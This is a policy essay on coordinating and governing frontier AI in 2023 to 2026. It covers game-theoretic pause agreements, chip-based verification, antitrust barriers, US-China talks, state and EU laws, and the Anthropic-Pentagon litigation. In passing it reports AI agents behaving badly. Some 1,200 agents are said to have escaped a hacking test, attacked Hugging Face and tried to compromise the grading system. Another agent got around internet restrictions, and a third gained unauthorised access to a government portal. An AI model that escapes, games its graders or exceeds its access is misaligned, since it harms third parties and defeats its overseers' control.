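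AI companies have a similar problem. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) observes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

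### What makes restraint pay

Suppose two companies agree to hold back a dangerous technology. If both keep the agreement, each gains 3 units. A company that secretly cheats gains 5 if nobody finds out and 0 if its rival catches it. If q is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − q) on average, so keeping the agreement pays when

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − q), or q ≥ 0.4

Restraint is therefore worthwhile once detection is at least 40 per cent likely. Without inspection, each company does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If both race, each might gain only 1, although both could have gained 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

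Other tools change how good the inspectors have to be.

| Situation | What changes in the example | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone | Nothing | 40% |
| A contract with an enforceable fine of 2 | A cheater who is caught ends up with −2 | About 29% |
| Liability for harm | Damages cut the gain from undetected cheating to 4 | 25% |
| A much bigger prize | Undetected cheating pays 30 | 90% |

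The last row is the most worrying for transformative technology, because a company or country that expects to win lasting power has far more to gain by cheating. Inspectors also have to detect violations quickly, because the prospect of being caught does little to deter a cheater who expects to have an unbeatable lead by then.

A contract restrains a company only as far as a court can enforce it. Some AI researchers have proposed a "windfall clause", in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if it grows enormous, for example to 1 per cent of the world economy. In The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, asks what reason a company of that size would have to keep its promise. Liability doesn't require rivals to agree, but a company worth $1 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage has to consider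 only a tenth of the harm, because it can't pay more than it is worth.

A company can also promise to hold back only if its rivals do, which protects it from being the only one to stop. Such pledges matter because even good inspection doesn't guarantee restraint. Suppose cheating is 60 per cent likely to be detected, so that racing while a rival holds back is worth 2 on average, compared with 3 if both hold back. If the rival races, holding back is worth 0 and racing is worth 1. Holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Believable pledges can make a company more confident that its rival will hold back.

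AI might help rivals find terms they can both accept. Suppose two companies each privately tell a program how long they want to pause if the other does the same, and the program announces only the shorter answer. If one company says six months and the other says two, both pause for two. Neither can gain by lying, and the more cautious company reveals only that it wanted at least two months. A trusted person could do this just as well, but an AI could be more useful for an agreement with hundreds of connected terms.

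The evidence for AI-assisted bargaining comes mostly from citizens rather than from rivals who hide information from each other. Taiwan has used software to find statements that opposing groups both support. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, people in Britain who discussed political questions preferred an AI's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Assadi lists hidden information and the inability to make binding commitments as separate obstacles to agreement. A mediator helps with the first, but finding good terms doesn't give the parties a reason to keep them.

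An AI could also inspect a rival's secret data, report only whether the rival had kept the agreement, and then delete what it had seen. Both sides would first need to be sure that nobody had given the AI a secret loyalty.

### The missile treaty of 1987

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet government had also let American inspectors onto its missile bases, about forty years after it refused the inspections proposed in the Baruch Plan.

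Each side began by declaring how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked these figures, watched crews destroy the missiles, and could visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Up to 30 inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked any departing vehicle that could hold a banned missile. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to see inside the containers.

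The treaty had several advantages that an AI agreement would lack. The missiles were large and had no civilian use. After 1991 the permitted number was zero, so inspectors could have proved a violation by finding a single missile. The two governments also kept the nuclear warheads, so they gave up less.

The United States, though a democracy, also had secrets to protect. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site, but they dropped the demand in 1987 when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept it. American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings.

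Gorbachev was a reformer who wanted to spend less on the military, so the treaty is weak evidence about what a more secretive dictator would accept. But his government kept the treaty, which had inspectors, while secretly breaking the ban on biological weapons, which had none, and this difference strongly supports inspection.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Russia had started secretly developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s, but the United States did not accuse it publicly until 2014. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The United States withdrew in August 2019, partly because China had never joined and was free to build such missiles. Continuing the inspections might not have saved the treaty, since they covered only declared sites and relations had worsened for other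 reasons. Still, the treaty had kept these missiles out of Europe for many years.

### Counting chips

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI focus on computing power, because it is easier to count than ideas or software. A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The largest data centres use so much electricity and cooling that satellites can find them.

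In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a full system for verifying rules on AI training. Governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained that model. Inspectors could later repeat a short stretch of the training to check that the recorded process produced the snapshot. They would need to examine only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden project used 1 per cent of a country's chips and inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the project's chips (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

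A chip's response time could also help to verify its location. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a computer at a known location within two milliseconds, round trip, must be no more than 300 kilometres away. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose combining security features in the chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several methods at once.

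None of this would detect a project that used only unregistered chips. Companies have already sold millions of chips without the necessary features, smugglers have moved some of them across borders, and China makes its own. A government with physical possession of a chip may also find a way to tamper with it.

Deciding what to limit is also hard, because companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and much of a model's ability now comes from further training after the first large run. A fixed limit on computing power would also become weaker every month. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in two years, which would be much easier to hide.

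Thorough inspections also reveal valuable secrets, a problem that troubled negotiators in 1946 and 1987. Encryption might let inspectors check a training record without reading it, but no two rival governments are known to have tried this. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. This is sensible, but a treaty signed now would have to rely on methods that engineers have not finished.

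### A democratic lead or an agreement with everyone

Because rivals can't yet check each other reliably, some people want democracies to get so far ahead that they can set the terms. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips from its adversaries and build powerful AI quickly. The coalition would gain a military advantage and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually its strongest opponents would have little choice but to accept a similar bargain.

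Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had co-written the work on growth and existential risk, argued along the same lines in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe, while a two-month lead would leave no margin. Chhabra (2025) told a U.S. Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up. Anthropic has also argued, in two scenarios for 2028, that democracies already hold a substantial lead in computing and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

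The main objection to this strategy is that it gives the other side more reason to race. In the example with 60 per cent detection, falling behind was worth 0. If a country expects that falling behind would put it permanently under its rival's power, that outcome might be worth −10 instead. It should then hold back only if it is at least 92 per cent sure its rival will do the same, up from 50 per cent. A lead also makes people safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety and the coalition's members remain democracies.

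The alternative is an agreement that includes authoritarian states. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, its governance must extend beyond the coalition. It proposes that the United Nations begin work on verification, using arms control methods that work when governments distrust each other. It also proposes giving a body with wider legitimacy the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

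The main objection is that a dictatorship could sign the agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, while courts and journalists made cheating harder for the democracies. The agreement would then slow only the countries that kept it. The INF Treaty is good evidence against this objection for missiles, but weaker evidence for AI until inspectors can monitor chips as they monitored missiles at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk.

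These strategies overlap, because a country with a lead has something to offer in negotiations. Amodei now wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. These aims conflict somewhat, because export controls encourage China to make more of its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to count. Waiting for a bigger lead is also risky, because a lead can be short, as the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was.

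### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. By June the company had replaced it with something closer to a conditional pledge. Felstead quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". This promise was weaker than the old one but easier to believe, because Anthropic could keep it without losing the market to a rival.

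An accident in July made the danger more concrete. About 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, escaped from a test of their hacking ability. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading the test.

Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for a pause. Fortune (2026) stressed the need to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules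 at the same time. Some signatories wanted more. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared AI that improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still support building these tools early. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that companies and governments may need to slow development in many possible futures, and that if they haven't prepared, they will either fail to slow it or have to use much worse methods.

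Several companies paused some work on their own. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said that this pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

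These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that no company will ever stop alone. A company's own accidents can also hurt it, so it may prefer to stop for a while after a frightening one. But the pauses were short and came after something had gone wrong, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed a more lasting arrangement in three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models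 are advanced enough for researchers to learn from. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns an AI company, supported him the same day.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. By December, Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* found that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* doubts the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, one of the best known, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Soviet and American arms inspectors worked for the rival of the country they inspected, so nobody doubted they would report a violation. A law could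 bring AI evaluators closer to that independence by letting a public body choose them and guaranteeing their access.

### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei warned that some forms of coordination in his second step would be "legally challenging". The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

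The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would stop work on similar models until the problem was solved. Felstead compares three ways of doing this.

| Design | Does it bind rivals? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
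| Each company decides for itself | No | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same outside auditor | Partly | Moderate, since one company's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The companies sign an agreement with one another | Yes | High, since a court might treat it as a plain limit on output |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Courts generally won't enforce illegal agreements, so the companies couldn't hold each other to the pause in court. Safety may not be an accepted defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it had caused.

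In a lawsuit reported on 21 September, customers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of people who pay for their services, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Such a lawsuit makes company lawyers more cautious, even though filing it doesn't show that there was an agreement.

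AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption (Koenig, October 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that companies don't need an exemption for real safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

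Kanter is probably right about sharing test methods or warnings of security flaws. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, and a similar statement for AI would help. But the 2014 statement doesn't clearly cover an agreement about how fast to develop products. The law on joint research ventures also gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

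An agreement to slow down warrants suspicion because it could save the companies a great deal of money on computing while their customers kept paying. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can sincerely fear its product and also profit from a slower race, so courts would have trouble separating the two motives.

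A law could solve both problems. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop when their models crossed a dangerous threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. The statute would also bind companies that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. Without such a law, Felstead would allow only a narrow safety arrangement, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

### The American and Chinese warning channel

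The United States and China announced a much more modest agreement after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI".

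A warning channel is easier to agree on than a limit, because both governments gain if neither mistakes an accident for an attack. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that each country would first have to legally require its AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two sides would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

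On 10 November, the U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected a summit in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. A week after his speech, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither the September announcement nor Bessent's plans included a right of inspection or a limit on AI development.

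### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November, publishing different plans within hours of each other. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10.

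A shared measure would help, but this one has weaknesses. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its own code. The plan also doesn't specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. This leaves two terms from the race example undefined: the chance of detection and the penalty for being caught.

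Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law instead. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants speed limits on AI that develops its own successors. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. It also reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

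Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company has also begun to wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

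## How democratic governments and courts have dealt with frontier AI, 2023–2026

When Amodei asked for a law in November 2026, democratic governments had been working on frontier AI for three years. They had held summits, set up testing institutes, passed several laws and opened investigations. Two American courts had also ruled on how far the government may go against an AI company that defies it. Each response can be judged by whether officials noticed the danger, decided in time to affect it, bound the people with the most power, and corrected their own mistakes.

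### Bletchley and the testing institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body whose scientists test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

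These institutes hired people who could test a model themselves, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator had depended on what TEPCO chose to tell it. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but the companies gave access voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, again with no penalty for breaking the promise.

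Political support then weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute in June. In July 2024, Britain's Labour government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

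In October 2023 President Biden issued a binding order that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Popper valued elections because they let people reverse bad policies, but a new government can reverse a protective policy just as easily, especially one made only by executive order.

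### Europe's AI Act

The European Union passed the broadest binding law, but slowly. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring software, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with voluntary codes, partly to protect young European companies such as France's Mistral. They failed, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

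The duties in the EU's AI Act take effect in stages. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document how they built them. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company offering such a model must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw one, and impose large fines.

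The Act also regulates high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready and companies complained about the cost. Legislators moved most to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028. Correcting an unrealistic timetable is sensible, though the industry also wanted the delay.

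The Act does less to restrain governments. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and normally need permission from a court or an independent authority. But the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop a European government from building an automated army.

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect 64 months after the AI Act was first proposed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could reach the same level after 64 months with about 1/256 of the computing power, and a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would miss many models as capable as those legislators had in mind.

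### California tries again

Most leading American AI companies are based in California, so its laws affect them directly. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that because it covered models based on their size and cost, it might miss smaller models put to dangerous uses and give the public false confidence.

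Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

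| | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Companies offering the models in the EU | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2025, enforceable a year later | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits | Would have begun in 2025 | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations |
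| SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue would lose $100 million by delaying a model for a month to finish its safety tests. A $1 million fine would not change its decision, even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the company would have a financial reason to wait if it thought that fine was more than about 17 per cent likely. California's law may still work through embarrassment and lawsuits, since a company that breaks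 its own published framework creates evidence against itself.

SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own standards. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires audits. The original version of SB 813, a California bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to submit to inspection, but certifiers could compete for customers by being lenient.

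California's SB 53 might not cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It separately covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute for months. However, the law requires state officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year, so legislators have a regular opportunity to close such gaps.

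States passed AI laws because Congress had not, although the federal government is best placed to regulate the whole industry. Both the industry and the federal government have resisted these laws. In 2025 technology investors and executives set up a political fund with more than $100 million, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. That July, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump nevertheless ordered the Justice Department to create a team to challenge such laws in court.

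### The White House accord

The Trump administration's measures have been voluntary. In June 2026, apparently because frontier models had become better at hacking, the president ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

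The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to enter computer systems without permission. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and repairs faults. An outside auditor checks the monitoring and the internal team's work, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes managers fix any problems the auditor finds.

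The layers resemble the way large companies check their accounts, but public companies face legal penalties for false ones. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

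The accord originally had no deadlines for these layers, but the government and the companies met on 3 December to set some. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The deadlines make it easier for journalists and legislators to notice a broken promise. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, who will begin work more than five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

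Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding, so it could become the basis for a law. A new group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons put the courts under more pressure than any of these laws did. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military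 used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, American agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Human analysts can study only some of those records, but AI could use them to profile almost everyone. Such surveillance may be lawful only because nobody could do it when legislators wrote the law.

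On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without limits. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it. About an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

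The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures by the end of March and made the block permanent on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The official explanation was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The government had also suggested that Anthropic might shut off or alter its model during an operation, but later abandoned that claim. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

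The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law under review | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create a "supply chain risk" | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
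| Failure to give notice first | Violated the Constitution | A harmless error |
| Result | The wider bans are permanently blocked | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the Washington court could distinguish the California ruling without rejecting it, because the second law defines a risk more broadly. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive despite having the same basic facts.

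Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The evidence of refusals looks weak because the incident that the government kept raising in California involved the CDC, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had also worked with officials to fix the problem.

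The government's broader argument is stronger. Voters elect the president, who answers to Congress and the courts, whereas nobody elects the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that judges should review national security claims, but he argues that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military operations. Judge Lin objected to the Pentagon's attempt to damage Anthropic's other business, but she did not dispute its right to choose another supplier. Anthropic had told her court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, a threat large enough to keep most companies from speaking out.

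The Washington ruling may discourage safeguards as well as criticism. Mondaq concludes that ordinary model training, safety guardrails and limits on use could count as "manipulation" if they might deny the government a function it wants. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) adds that agencies might use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs. The proposal that military AI should refuse to help with a coup depends on training models to disobey some orders, and a company that did this could now lose its government contracts for it.

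Both rulings were still in force in November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, contractors that rely on Anthropic still face legal risk because, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

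The courts acted faster than any legislature. The government obeyed Judge Lin's first order, which came about a month after the president's. That is good evidence that independent courts can still restrain an American president. But neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or let it choose whom to kill, and neither ruling stops the Pentagon from asking another company to allow these uses. Congress would have to pass a law to bind every supplier.

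### Official investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and antitrust agency, is investigating several leading AI companies. According to Baker Botts, it is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and observers expect it to use legal compulsion to obtain documents and question executives. Evaluators inside AI companies lack this legal power.

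The FTC can use existing laws against AI companies. If a company advertises its model as safe while hiding evidence that it isn't, the agency could accuse it of deceiving customers. The usual remedy is an order to stop, with fines only if the company violates the order. These laws also protect consumers better than they protect people who never chose to deal with the company, such as the victims of an escaped AI agent.

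The FTC's independence is doubtful. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The companies under investigation have signed an accord with the White House. Ferguson has been sceptical of the industry's requests for special treatment, so the investigation may well be serious. But an agency this close to the president may treat companies according to whether they please him.

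In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry is examining how an AI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal. A parliamentary committee can question witnesses in public and recommend legal changes, but it cannot fine a company or order it to alter a model. Japan's parliament also used an inquiry after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. An inquiry can be even more useful after a minor incident, because legislators can then act before anyone is badly hurt. Foreign companies make nearly all frontier models, however, so Australian legislators may depend on those companies for the technical records they need.

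### China's faster rules

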